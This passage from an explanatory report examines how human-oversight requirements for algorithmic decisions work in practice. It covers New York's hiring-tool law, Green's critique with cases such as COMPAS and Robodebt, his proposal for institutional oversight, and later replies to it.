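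It also relied heavily on complaints but received hardly any, and its spokesperson told Columbia News Service that it had received none by September 2024. Rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. Those who did know might not have got through, because 75% of the calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about hiring tools went to the wrong place. The lack of complaints is therefore almost no evidence that employers were complying. A company could misread a low number of complaints about its own system in the same way, and could check by sending some test complaints and seeing where they go.

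The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DLA Piper lists better routing of complaints, training, written procedures and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. A demonstration could show how a recruiter sees a score, but the department would still need the employer's records to find out how much the score affected the decision. Separately, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

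### Green's case against relying on human oversight

New York's experience is an example of a wider problem that Green (2022) had already described in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills and official documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

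Green argues that none of these approaches protects the public well. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign them. Discretion does not help if staff override good advice and accept bad advice. None of the documents that call for meaningful oversight defines it, but together they indicate that reviewers should be able to disagree with a system, understand it and avoid depending on it. Reviewers in many jobs can already disagree with the system, but this usually brings little benefit. Explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and automation bias persists even after training.

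Green also argues that ineffective oversight can let an agency adopt a system that it would otherwise have to fix or reject, if people believe that a reviewer will catch the mistakes. His main example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court on COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness but let judges consider it in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

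Oversight can also shift blame from the people who choose a system to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the companies behind the software blamed its users. The detectives had made serious mistakes, but they had not chosen the software, which by the chief's own account was wrong 96% of the time. Green adds that this would be a problem even if reviewers were good at catching errors, because the people who chose the system could still blame them.

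Green quotes Allegheny County as saying that supervisors have "full discretion" over the score, and that the score did little unintended harm because workers were willing to use their own judgement. In interviews, some of those workers said they felt less free to use their judgement than the county suggested.

Green's alternative is *institutional oversight*, which has two stages. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for important decisions must first justify it in writing. It must show that the algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that the proposed form of human review works and that staff decide better with the algorithm than without it. The agency then publishes the justification. The public must have a chance to review it, and a democratic process must approve it, before the agency can use the algorithm. If an algorithm would need frequent overrides to be acceptable, Green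 advises improving or dropping it.

None of the rules in the table goes this far. The 2011 banking guidance came closest in one respect, since it asked for evidence that reviewers had changed models. The EU data protection supervisor's May 2026 checklist also asks institutions to examine their oversight, but they assess themselves.

### Replies to Green

Later research on bail judges supports Green's pessimism. But in Grimon and Mills's trial, a risk score helped teams of social workers protect children, which is evidence against a general claim that people cannot work well with algorithms. These mixed results weaken Green's first claim but strengthen the case for the proposal, because an agency can't assume its staff will resemble the social workers rather than the judges.

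Green also defines human oversight narrowly, as a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular output. Evidence about such judgements is not evidence against monitoring trends, auditing a system or giving people the power to suspend it. Article 26 of the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive both require some of this wider work, so the criticism applies less to them than to a rule that requires only a final human decision.

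An organisation may also involve a person in a decision for reasons other than accuracy. Someone about to lose her job may be owed a conversation with a person who can answer her and change the decision, even if this doesn't reduce mistakes. Green accepts that some decisions require human judgement for ethical reasons. This is a reason to give people a hearing, but an employer could not use it to argue that the hearing makes a faulty system safe.

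Agencies would struggle to produce the required evidence in advance. An agency can test an algorithm in the background, as Mass General Brigham did with its sepsis model, but it cannot test how staff respond until they see the outputs. Results from elsewhere are an uncertain guide, since the first version of that model varied so much between hospitals. The approval process would therefore have to allow limited trials, with an end date and a comparison group. This seems compatible with Green's purpose, though a trial exposes some people to a system before anyone has shown it to be safe.

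Democratic approval can fail. An Australian Cabinet committee approved Robodebt based on a proposal that did not mention income averaging. Publishing the proposal would have let more critics read it, but they would have seen the same misleading description. An independent reviewer would need to compare the proposal with what the software does. Approval would also have to lapse when the software changes, because otherwise the version the public approved could be one the supplier has since replaced.
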